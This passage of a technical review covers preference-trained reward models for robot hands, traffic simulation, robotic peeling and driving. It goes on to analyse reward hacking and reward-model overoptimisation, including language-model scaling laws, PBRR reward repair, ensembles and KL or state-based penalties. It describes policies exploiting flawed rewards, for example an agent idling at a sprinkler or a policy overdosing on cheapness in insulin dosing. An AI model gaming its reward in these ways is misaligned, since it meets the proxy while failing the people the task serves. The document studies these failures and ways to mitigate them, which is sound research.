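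The four new tasks test whether the reward model works beyond the tasks it learned from, though they are close variants of those tasks. Two involve catching a pen, one placing an egg, and one throwing and catching two objects at once. Since the reward model receives only finger data, a new object doesn't change the form of its input. The fine-tuned policies were ahead on all four, but about half of their total advantage comes from one of the pen-catching tasks, where they led by 33% to 9%. Neither kind of policy succeeded in the two-object task, so the labellers were comparing failed attempts.

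### The cost in task success

Average success on the 17 training tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.47. On the new tasks it barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47.

One strange figure inflates the first of these drops. For the one-handed task, the researchers report a success rate of 0.98 before fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.94, and a rate of 0.40 afterwards. A rate between 0 and 1 that averages 0.98 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so this is either a mistake or a different measure, such as the number of successes in one run. Without this task, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48, a drop of five percentage points instead of eight.

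Success fell on 11 of the 17 tasks, rose on four and stayed the same on two. This table compares success with the labellers' choices for some of these tasks.

| Task | Fine-tuned chosen | Original chosen | Original success | Fine-tuned success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncap a pen | 74% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Pass an object between hands | 55% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Push a block | 48% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
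| Open a door outward | 48% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 43% | 14% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Open a door inward | 31% | 19% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Grasp and place an object | 26% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

On several tasks, the hands looked clearly more human with little or no drop in success. The worst case was grasping and placing, where success fell by 21 points and the labellers found the result no more human-like. Using the same weight for every task therefore doesn't strike the same balance between success and human-likeness in each.

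The figures for single tasks are noisy. Each is an average over ten policies whose success rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so its standard error is about 0.1. In a separate diversity test, the researchers trained ten pen policies on the task reward alone and got an average of 75%, compared with 66% here. The rise to 78% on the pen task may therefore be luck. The small average loss across all the tasks is better supported.

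Ding and colleagues expected adding a regulariser to lower scores somewhat. A few of the 17 tasks were also too hard for the policies to begin with. On one of these, flipping a switch, both kinds of policy scored zero under the simulator's strict definition of success, so a regulariser could not lower the score.

### Hand-written penalties for comparison

Collecting labels to train a reward model is worthwhile only if the model does better than a simple hand-written formula. The researchers tested two common penalties, one on squared joint torques and one on energy use (torque times joint speed), across four tasks. They set the penalty weights at 0.01 and 0.02 times the scale of the task reward.

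| Task | Original | With learned score | With torque and energy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a thrown object | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pass an object between hands | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Uncap a pen | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

On the first two tasks, the penalties reduced success no more than the learned score did. They reduced it more only on the bottle and pen tasks, which need a firm grip and therefore torque. This shows that a general rule about movement can be wrong for a particular task.

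The experiment is less convincing as a comparison of the two methods. The penalised policies apparently trained with the penalties from the beginning, for 20,000 episodes, whereas the other policies learned the task first and received the learned score later. A policy penalised for torque from its first attempt may never discover how to twist a cap. A fairer test would add the penalties during fine-tuning, at several weights.

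The researchers also report that penalised hands still twisted or overstretched their fingers. They support this with pictures and their own description. The five labellers did not compare the penalised hands with the others, so it is not known how their votes would have split.

### Changing the weight and removing the task reward

Ding and colleagues tried different values of the weight α, with and without scaling the learned score to the running task reward. Scaling with a small α usually gave higher success while keeping the learned score fairly high. They judged these settings from training curves, which show how the weight affects task success and the reward model's score, but not how the hands would look to people.

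Another experiment removed the task reward altogether. The policy then maximised

learned score − β × ln(π(action)/π0(action))

where π0 is again the reference policy. The second term is, on average, a KL penalty, as in the usual objective for language models. The researchers set β to 20 and tested it on passing an object between hands and on two catching tasks. The learned score rose, but the task reward stayed very low. Larger values of β gave similar results.

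They attribute the failure to the difference between the two goals. In a language model, the reward model scores the quality of the answer, so raising the score also makes the model better at its task. But a reward model for finger movement doesn't measure whether the hand caught anything.

The explanation makes sense, but the result is still odd. The learned score can rise by at most 2 per step, from −1 to 1. At the best trade-off, the KL penalty should not exceed the gain in score, so with β at 20 the policy's divergence from the reference should average at most 0.1 per step (or 0.2 if the program adds the scores of the two hands). That is small compared with the earlier example, in which a policy that went from curling its fingers 90% of the time to 50% had a divergence of 0.51. If the reference policy could do the task, a policy this close to it should usually retain much of the skill.

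Small departures can add up in a task like catching, where one badly timed movement drops the object. The reference policy may also have been weak at the task, or training may have stopped far from the best trade-off. Ding and colleagues don't provide enough detail to tell. They also didn't test the task reward, the learned score and a KL penalty together, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether a KL penalty would have helped their main method.

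### Tasks with no human-like candidate

The three tasks that the researchers dropped show that comparisons can't make up for a policy's inability to do the task. With the kettle and with a door that closes outward, the policies could not learn to do the job reliably. A score for natural finger movement did not help, and there is no reason to expect it would, because a hand can move naturally near a kettle without ever touching it.

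The policies failed differently at swinging a cup. None of them found a human-like way to do it, even when the researchers chose a sensible starting grip and worked hard on the task reward. The labellers could only choose between unnatural movements, and more rounds of comparison were unlikely to produce a natural one. The reward model's scores also did not match the labellers' preferences on this task.

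Leaving these tasks out was reasonable, but it means the averages of 35.7% and 13.4% cover only tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning had already found behaviour worth comparing. An engineer with a new task has a lower chance of success, because some new tasks will be like the cup task. A few human demonstrations might provide the missing behaviour, but the study deliberately used none.

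### One real hand

The researchers also tried the method on a real robot with one hand mounted on an arm. The robot carried out sequences of actions produced by policies trained in simulation. The two tasks were pulling the cap off a pen fixed to a table and pushing a cube to a target.

Ding and colleagues report that the fine-tuned policies completed both tasks and moved more smoothly and naturally than the originals. They show two trials for each condition but give no success rates or counts of human judgements for the real robot. They also say that fine-tuning won't generally improve task performance. Smoother movements could plausibly transfer better from a simulator to a machine with friction and delay, but four pairs of recordings can't establish this.

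### Realism in simulated traffic

Companies that develop autonomous cars test them in simulators, where the surrounding vehicles need to drive the way people do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) used human judgements to improve three existing traffic models. They call the method TrafficRLHF.

The researchers took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, and had a traffic model called CTG continue each scene in five ways. CTG starts from random noise and gradually turns it into paths for all the vehicles. As it does so, an engineer can steer it towards an objective, such as avoiding collisions. Labellers with driving experience watched the five versions and picked the most realistic, which gave four preference pairs. If they answered that none looked realistic, the researchers paired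 each of the five with the recorded human traffic and counted the recording as preferred.

This rule makes bad material useful, but it mixes two kinds of information. Some pairs contain a labeller's choice between two simulations. In others, no labeller saw the winner, and the reward model learns only to score recorded traffic above generated traffic. Cao and colleagues don't say how many pairs were of each kind.

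Their reward model reuses the part of CTG that interprets the scene, adds a small network on top and averages its score over time. The model's accuracy on new comparisons levelled off quickly as they added labels, and then varied more from one training run to the next. They suspected overfitting and used a version trained on only 200 samples.

The traffic study fine-tuned each model with a modified version of PPO, combining the model's original training objective with the learned score, which had a weight between 0.1 and 0.5 depending on the model. The robot-hand study used the same form of objective, but there the learned score restrained a policy that had no human model to follow. The traffic models learned from recorded driving, so the learned score supplements an original objective that already trained them to imitate people.

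The researchers simulated 100 new scenes for ten seconds each. They counted a failure whenever a vehicle collided or left the road, and measured realism by how far the distributions of acceleration and jerk differed from those in real traffic. Lower figures are better on both measures.

| Objective given to CTG | Failures before | Failures after | Deviation from real traffic before | Deviation after |
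|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 45.5% | 21.4% | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Reach a set point | 38.7% | 34.1% | 0.564 | 0.734 |
| Hold a target speed | 17.9% | 15.6% | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| Obey a speed limit | 16.5% | 15.2% | 0.359 | 0.361 |

The headline 80% reduction in failures comes from the first row, the setting where the researchers had collected their comparisons. With the last three objectives, failures fell by only 8% to 13%, and steering vehicles to a set point made the traffic less realistic than before. Cao and colleagues suggest that the steering outweighed the learned score.

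The same reward model also improved two other traffic models, BITS and TrafficGen, though by less. Failures fell from 31% to 23% for BITS and from 39% to 22% for TrafficGen. When the researchers collected new comparisons on each model's own output, failures fell a little further, to 21% and 18%. That fits the general advice to collect comparisons on behaviour from the policy that will be trained.

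But nobody showed the improved traffic to people. The paper reports a "human preference" result in which CTG's cost fell from 13.2 to 3.7, but the reward model itself computed that figure and fine-tuning had optimised it, so it would have improved even if the traffic had looked no better to anyone. The labels record what observers judged to be realistic, but the independent evidence covers only safety and how closely the traffic matches what drivers do. Collisions and road departures are also easy to define in code, and the researchers did not fine-tune a comparison model with a simple penalty for them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement needed human judgement.

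### Refining a robot's knife work

A person can see at a glance whether an apple has been peeled well, but that judgement is hard to write as a formula. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used human ratings to refine the technique of a robot arm that already had the basic skill. The raters judged the peel, so the study tests whether people like the result, not whether the arm moves like a person's.

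The researchers first steered the arm by hand through 50 peeling strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. They trained a base policy on these demonstrations, using two wrist cameras and a force sensor. It peeled cucumbers well but was less reliable on apples and potatoes, so they fine-tuned it only for those two.

Their labels were ratings instead of pairwise comparisons, and all of them came from one expert. For every half-second of a stroke, the expert put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories. Each whole stroke also received a score from 0 to 9 under a fixed guide, in which 3 means too short and 9 means long and thin. A lookup table converted both ratings to values between 0 and 1. For apples, the reward at each moment was

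0.85 × thickness value + 0.15 × overall value

unless the thickness value was below 0.1, in which case the thickness value alone counted. The weights for potatoes were 0.75 and 0.25.

A small network learned to predict this reward from the robot's observations and action. It had numerical targets, so it needed no Bradley–Terry model. On strokes kept out of training, it agreed with the expert's ordering of pairs over 90% of the time. The fixed guide probably helped, because length and thickness are much easier to predict than a free judgement of quality.

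Lin and colleagues then froze the base policy and trained a second, smaller policy to add a correction to each of its actions. The second policy learned to reproduce the difference between the demonstrated action and the base policy's action, with each moment weighted in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the reward. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential weighting, except that β divides the reward there and multiplies it here. A further term penalised large corrections. The robot made no new attempts during this stage, so the method is weighted imitation, not reinforcement learning.

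| Training | Apple success | Apple score (0–9) | Potato success | Potato score (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuned on thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuned on overall score only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Both, without a frozen base policy | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |

Each figure comes from five trials, so successes rose from three to five for apples and from four to five for potatoes. With five successes in five trials, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 57% to 100%. The scores give somewhat better evidence, particularly for apples, where the average nearly doubled.

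The results for the separate ratings are hard to explain. The overall score can change the apple reward by at most 0.15, yet leaving it out reduced success from 100% to 40%, below the base policy. Either the outcome is very sensitive to small changes in the reward or five trials are too few to show the real differences. Lin and colleagues note that apples have a slippery, curved surface and leave little room for error, so a slightly worse policy may fail every time.

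Freezing the base policy seems to have mattered a great deal, because the policy lost the ability to peel apples when the researchers adjusted it directly with the same reward. In this study, the demonstrations restrained the policy, and the human ratings only determined which parts of them it followed more closely. The roles were almost reversed in the robot-hand study, where the task reward taught the skill and the preferences restrained the policy.

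### Newer work with human labels

Much of the recent work on human judgements of motion has purposes other than regularising policies. *HumanTracker* lists three examples: InstructMotion uses comparisons to improve motion generated from text, MotionCritic learns to score motion quality, and the Motion Turing Test measures whether a humanoid robot's motion appears human. It also notes that learned rewards in robotics are mostly used to get tasks done.

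*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a newer study on real robots, does address how a task is done. The researchers argue that "which run is better overall?" is often a bad question. Their example is a robot that moves toast to a plate. In one run it uses its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The researchers let people name the qualities that mattered to them and compare the runs on each one. For the toast task, 295 pairs of runs produced 1,477 judgements under 41 labels, some of which were rewordings of the same idea. Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall comparison, because the viewer watched the pair once and answered several questions about it.

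The reward model takes a recording and the name of a quality, and returns a score for that quality. The policy learns to reproduce recorded actions given the scores of the run they came from, and at test time the operator gives it high scores as input. The method uses no separate task reward or weighted sum. On four real tasks, it beat the next-best alternative by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. Policies that learned only from success and failure put plates in the right place but often dropped them.

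In simulation, the new method's advantage over single overall preferences varied. With the same number of judgements, it succeeded at rearranging objects 84% of the time, against 79% for overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. On a task that rewarded speed, it completed much more work in the same time. In the training runs for that task, fast runs went only to the wrong peg and slow runs only to the right one, but the policy learned to move quickly to the right peg.

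The toast example is a reason to keep the task reward separate from a preference-trained regulariser. If a checker already establishes whether the toast reached the plate, labellers need only compare how the robot handled it. But "human-like" can still combine several qualities, such as smoothness and apparent purpose. Asking about each quality separately might reduce the "not sure" answers, which made up half the judgements in the robot-hand study. Torne and colleagues did not test this, since they measured people's preferences and did not ask about human-likeness.

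*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained to drive more aggressively. The researchers used moments when human drivers had taken over from the automatic system to identify situations that reveal a driving style, and assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving. The reward was how close the planned path came to the human driver's. Despite the paper's title, they used no reward model trained on comparisons. An added imitation loss kept the planner near its earlier behaviour.

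Five professional annotators compared the results without knowing which model had produced each path. They rated the reinforcement-learning version as better than or equal to the original model in 75.2% of cases, compared with 65.3% for a version trained by ordinary imitation of the same clips. The researchers had chosen 199 clips in which the original model departed clearly from the style they wanted. The evaluation shows that annotators could recognise the intended style, but not that they would want to ride in the car. Basu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises the method for adjusting driving style without explicitly considering safety, and the style experiment measured annotators' choices and distances between paths but not collisions.

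*WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving situations, includes public ratings from expert labellers, who scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments. Only the validation part of the data has these ratings, so there are few to train on. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) used 120 of the 478 rated scenes for training and the other 358 for testing. Its method adjusts how strongly a driving model's reasoning guides the path it plans. The best version scored 8.30, ahead of several forms of reward-based fine-tuning but only 0.07 above the model's default setting, and the researchers chose that version based on its results on the test scenes.

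The score in that experiment comes from comparing a planned path with paths that people rated earlier, so no one judged the new paths. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such ratings depend on the raters' instructions and on how a scene is presented. It also warns that training on such a score may fit the planner to the metric's thresholds instead of improving its driving.

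## Exploitation of the task reward and of the reward model

A policy can exploit any score it is trained on, and adding a preference-trained regulariser means it is trained on two. The task reward may be high for behaviour that nobody wants, in which case the reward model's score should discourage that behaviour. The reward model may also score some strange behaviour too highly, and the policy may then adopt that behaviour to increase its score.

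The pen formula has a flaw of the first kind because it adds 5 for each unit of distance between pen and cap, with no upper limit. With both hands in place and the cap 0.1 from the pen, the policy earns 0.91 per step. If the right hand threw the cap so that it was 1 from the pen, the policy would lose the 0.61 it earned for keeping that hand on the cap, but its total reward per step would rise to about 4.8.

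Viewers would presumably dislike this, but the learned score could do little to prevent it. In Ding and colleagues' set-up, the score can add or subtract at most α times the average task reward. With α at 0.1 and an average of 4.8, the worst possible score gives only 0.96 less reward per step than the best, so throwing the cap still increases the total reward. Their reward model also receives no data about the cap. A weak regulariser that scores only style can't reliably correct a task reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

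### Repairing a flawed task reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed a method for such cases, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). They describe it in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which they first posted in October 2025 and have since revised. PBRR keeps the flawed task reward and learns a correction from preference comparisons:

repaired reward = task reward + correction

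PBRR's repaired reward resembles the weighted sum of task reward and learned score, but it uses the comparisons differently. Ding and colleagues fitted the learned score alone to people's answers, then chose its weight, α. PBRR applies the Bradley–Terry model to the sum of the task reward and the correction, so the correction has to capture only what the task reward gets wrong, and there is no α to choose. However, labellers must judge each run as a whole, including task performance.

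In each round, the program trains a policy on the current repaired reward and pairs its runs with runs of a fixed reference policy. A labeller picks the better run in each pair, and the program refits the correction to all the labeller's choices so far. The reference policy is there to expose, by comparison, whatever the new policy is doing wrong, rather than to restrain training, as it would in a KL penalty.

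The loss has three terms:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (squared corrections to both runs, where the original task reward ranked the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (squared correction to the preferred run, where it ranked the pair wrongly)

The second term discourages changes where the task reward was already right. Where it was wrong, the third term penalises corrections to the winner's score, which encourages lowering the loser's score instead. Without this penalty, raising the winner's score would fit the preference just as well, because the preference loss depends only on the difference between the two totals.

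To see why this helps, suppose the task reward gives 1.0 to a crossed grip, 0.8 to a curled grip and 0.5 to the reference policy's slow, cautious grip. The trained policy uses the crossed grip, but a labeller prefers the cautious one.

| Grip | Original reward | Both scores changed equally | Only the loser's score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Curled | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
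| Cautious (reference) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both corrections score the cautious grip 0.3 above the crossed one, so they fit the answer equally well. But changing both scores equally gives the cautious grip the highest score of all, so the policy will copy the reference. Lowering only the loser's score leaves the curled grip with the highest score, so the policy tries that next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the first outcome when they removed the two extra terms in a small grid task. The policy learned to repeat the reference policy's actions and did not explore the rest of the grid.

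The two extra terms suit a task reward that is too generous to bad behaviour, which the researchers believe covers most known cases of exploitation. PBRR doesn't require such a reward, and the weight of the extra terms shrinks over the rounds. When the researchers started from rewards that were too harsh on good behaviour, PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives, although it needed more comparisons in the grid task. It can still miss the best behaviour. If people would like a fourth grip best but the task reward gives it only 0.3, PBRR may never find it. Once the curled grip beats the cautious one, the task reward and the labeller agree, so the correction stops changing.

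The researchers prove that when the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The final policy maximises the repaired reward, so its runs can't rank below the reference policy's under that reward. If the repaired reward also agrees with every answer the labeller gave, the labeller can't rank them lower either. The proof assumes that the labeller judges runs by regret and makes no errors, and that the answers cover every run either policy can produce.

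### Tests with simulated labels

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known flaws in their rewards.

| Task | Flaw in the task reward | How a policy exploits it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Dose insulin | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
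| Merge cars onto a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | 361 |
| Water tomatoes on a grid | Counts dry tomatoes as watered if the agent is at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

A program generated the preferences in these tests, without human raters, by sampling from Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true reward. The results therefore show how well PBRR recovers a known reward function from noisy preferences, but none of the reward functions measured whether behaviour looked human.

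In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, PBRR finished above the reference policy on all four tasks. It also matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction without the extra loss terms, and keeping the flawed reward while penalising departures from the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all of them except on the motorway task, where learning from scratch did equally well. In repeats with nine random seeds, PBRR at some point significantly beat each of the other methods that learn from comparisons on the remaining three tasks.

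PBRR needed fewer comparisons than competing methods, but still a great many for human labelling. At the 10 to 20 seconds per answer that Ding and colleagues reported, a single round of the pandemic task would take 17 to 35 hours, and judging two lockdown histories surely takes longer than judging two hands.

The quality of the reference policy hardly mattered, and even a randomly initialised one worked about as well. The starting reward mattered more, since PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task when it started from a random reward network. Doubling the noise in the answers, so that an answer with a 90% chance of being right has only a 75% chance, also clearly lowered performance on that task, while a 10% increase in noise made no difference.

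A preference-trained regulariser could also use the one-sided correction. If the learned score mostly subtracts reward for movements people dislike, a strange grip can go unpenalised but can't earn a bonus. Nobody in this study tried that for style, and a score that is never positive brings back the problem of policies ending runs early to avoid further penalties.

### Bounded corrections

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), a different group from the traffic researchers, also add a learned correction to an existing reward. They fit the correction with the ordinary preference loss, keep it between −1 and 1 at each step, and rescale the existing reward to a standard deviation of 1. The correction can therefore reverse the order of two steps only if their existing rewards differ by less than two standard deviations.

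The main tests covered eight simulated robot tasks, and a program again supplied the answers. The existing reward was a rough hand-written formula, a formula written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. In the two tasks where the researchers also tried existing rewards without a correction, success never exceeded 60% without it and reached 100% with it. Success reached 100% even when they reversed the sign of the hand-written formula, because the correction network takes the existing reward as an input and can learn to undo it.

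The existing reward also protected the policy from bad labels. This table shows success at pressing a button.

| Existing reward | Randomly noisy answers | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

(The first column of results comes from a different base algorithm and a shorter training run, so it isn't comparable with the other two.)

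Five volunteers supplied 400 real comparisons for a window-opening task, and the correction again led to faster learning than starting from scratch. But the interface displayed each clip's total reward above it, so the volunteers' answers may partly reflect that number.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this method on their own tasks, it did poorly. On the tomato grid, the policy went straight to the sprinkler, and all its runs passed the same few tomatoes. Because the method compares the policy's runs only with each other, the preferences trained the correction only on that corner of the grid. Giving the method PBRR's loss closed the performance gap only on the motorway task, which suggests that the choice of runs to compare matters as well as the loss. The test was not an exact replication because it used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

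The two sets of results are compatible because Cao and colleagues mostly started from rewards that pointed towards the goal, while the sprinkler reward pointed away from it. A task reward that already gets the cap off the pen, but doesn't score what the fingers do, is closer to the rewards Cao and colleagues started from.

### Why high scores become unreliable

The policy also exploited the reward model in the tomato task. When the researchers learned a reward from scratch, the labelling program nearly always favoured runs that visited more tomato squares. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model rewarded the agent for being on any tomato square, although the true reward counted only the first visit to each. The policy therefore kept the agent on a single tomato square.

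Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe several ways this can happen. The mildest is random error. If the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, then choosing the highest learned score partly means choosing lucky errors. With normal distributions, the true score rises by only

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

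for each point of learned score. If these variances are 1 and 0.5, a policy that gains 3 points of learned score gains 2 points of true score. That is disappointing, but still a gain.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to a further problem, which is behaviour outside the reward model's training data. Suppose that in every labelled recording, straighter fingers looked better because the alternative was crossed fingers. The reward model may learn that straighter is always better. Training then carries the policy past the straightest fingers that labellers saw, to a hand bent rigidly backwards, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

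A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still fail in training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that captures this failure. The proxy is a learned or hand-written reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

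The definition suggests checking a regulariser by asking people whether the fine-tuned policy looks worse than the original. The robot hands pass this check on average, since after four rounds the labellers chose the fine-tuned hands much more often than the originals. However, a policy can still pass after its quality has peaked and fallen well below its best.

### Curves of over-optimisation

Measuring that peak required far more judgements than Gao and colleagues could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of texts. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language-model outputs against the smaller models' scores, and measured how the large model's score changed.

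It rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When the program generated many texts and kept the one with the highest learned score (best-of-n sampling), the gain in true score followed

d × (a − b × d)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n it lies at d = a/2b, and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it lies at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The top of the second curve is fairly flat: going half as far again as the peak loses only 11% of the gain.

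Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. That threshold applies to language models and doesn't transfer to small networks that take joint angles as input, but it is a reason not to assume that a reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons will withstand hard optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training and did not over-optimise more.

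*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these 2022 results to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It reports that the second formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

How far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons is the subject of a September 2026 study by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their mathematical model, every possible output has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, so the answers can't help anyone do better than pick the best of 2M draws. A policy with KL divergence K from the reference is also limited in how selective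 it can be. Together these give

gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the fraction of all outputs that would suit a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Each doubling of the comparisons makes at most another 0.69 of KL divergence useful. Beyond that, the policy is moving without information.

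The experiments are consistent with this account. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

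Aouad and colleagues did not test the case this report covers. They used no human answers, and they selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy instead of training one by reinforcement learning. Their theory also assumes a set of comparison pairs fixed in advance, so its limits don't apply when new comparisons are added.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy addresses the cause directly, because it adds that policy's behaviour to the training data. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit from their own curve rather than measuring it. If training covers the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the true score gains an extra b × d × ln k. A single round gains b × d at its peak, so covering that distance in four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is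 as good as the first and that the distances add up. In this calculation, the extra rounds do not reduce the losses from random noise.

The choice of runs to compare also matters. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced half of PBRR's pairs with pairs of runs from the current policy, early results worsened on the tomato and pandemic tasks and later results worsened on the insulin task. But the mixture eventually did better on the pandemic task. Comparing runs with those of a reference policy seems to be good for finding large faults, and comparing more similar runs may help once those faults are gone.

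Algorithms that learn from stored experience also need the stored rewards kept up to date, so Cao and colleagues recompute the reward of every stored step after each update to the reward model. Otherwise, the policy would keep learning from scores that the latest answers had already corrected. PPO largely avoids this problem because it trains on recent runs.

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained with different starting weights or different samples of the answers. If three models score a curled grip at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a rigid, splayed grip at 1.8, 0.9 and −0.6, the splayed grip has the higher average (0.7 against 0.5) but the lower minimum (−0.6 against 0.4). Training on the lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for the spread between scores, steers the policy away from behaviour that the models score very differently.

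An ensemble can't help where all its models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same labellers and recordings. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of language models in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The policy that stood on one tomato had trained with an ensemble of five, although the researchers used the models' disagreement to choose which pairs to label, not to lower uncertain scores.

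### Early stopping and KL penalties

Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the learned score keeps rising after the peak, so somebody has to judge the policy's behaviour at intervals to find it. On the insulin task, a reward that PBRR had repaired produced good policies at the usual length of training but worse ones when training ran much longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for about as many steps as the repair used.

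A KL penalty may have little more effect than stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the penalty raised the learned score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably raise the true score. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. A penalty is still more practical than choosing when to stop, because the policy settles at a certain distance instead of continuing to move away.

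### Penalising visited states instead of actions

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, so it can be small even when a single decision has large consequences. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and at the tenth the hand can keep hold of the pen or let go. The reference policy lets go 1% of the time. A new policy always lets go, but otherwise acts as the reference would in the same situation. The KL divergence between their actions is ln 100 = 4.6 at that step and zero at the others, so the average penalty is only 0.046 per step. Yet the new policy spends 90% of its time with the pen on the table, compared with 0.9% for the reference policy. The KL divergence between the situations they visit is 4.1, ninety times the average penalty.

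Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state, or each state-action pair. They recommend measuring these differences with the χ² divergence instead of KL. The χ² divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of (new frequency / reference frequency − 1)². It grows very quickly when the new policy spends much of its time in states the reference policy almost never visits, where a learned reward model's scores are least trustworthy.

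They prove that maximising the score minus such a penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the strength of the penalty as

standard deviation of the learned score × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between learned and true reward under the reference policy. At r = 0.9 the strength is 0.44 standard deviations, and at r = 0.5 it is 0.87. In practice nobody knows r, because people's comparisons don't reveal the true reward of each step.

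In their experiments, which included traffic, pandemic, insulin and language-model tasks, penalties on visited states led to higher true reward than penalties on actions in every environment. In some environments, they could hardly find a strength for the action penalty that both prevented hacking and allowed real improvement. But the state penalty needs a second network to estimate the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' states apart, and the policy could in principle exploit that network's errors too.

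A more basic limit is that the reference policy may be too weak to be worth staying close to, as it was in PBRR's tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the state-based method an advantage by using the true reward to choose its settings, but PBRR still did better because the reference policies were so weak. (On at least three of the four tasks, the chosen settings used KL on visited states, not χ².) A pen policy that already crosses its fingers before fine-tuning is also a poor reference. An anchor policy built from human demonstrations would be a better one, although a policy can exploit gaps in that too.

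### Does a small weight help?

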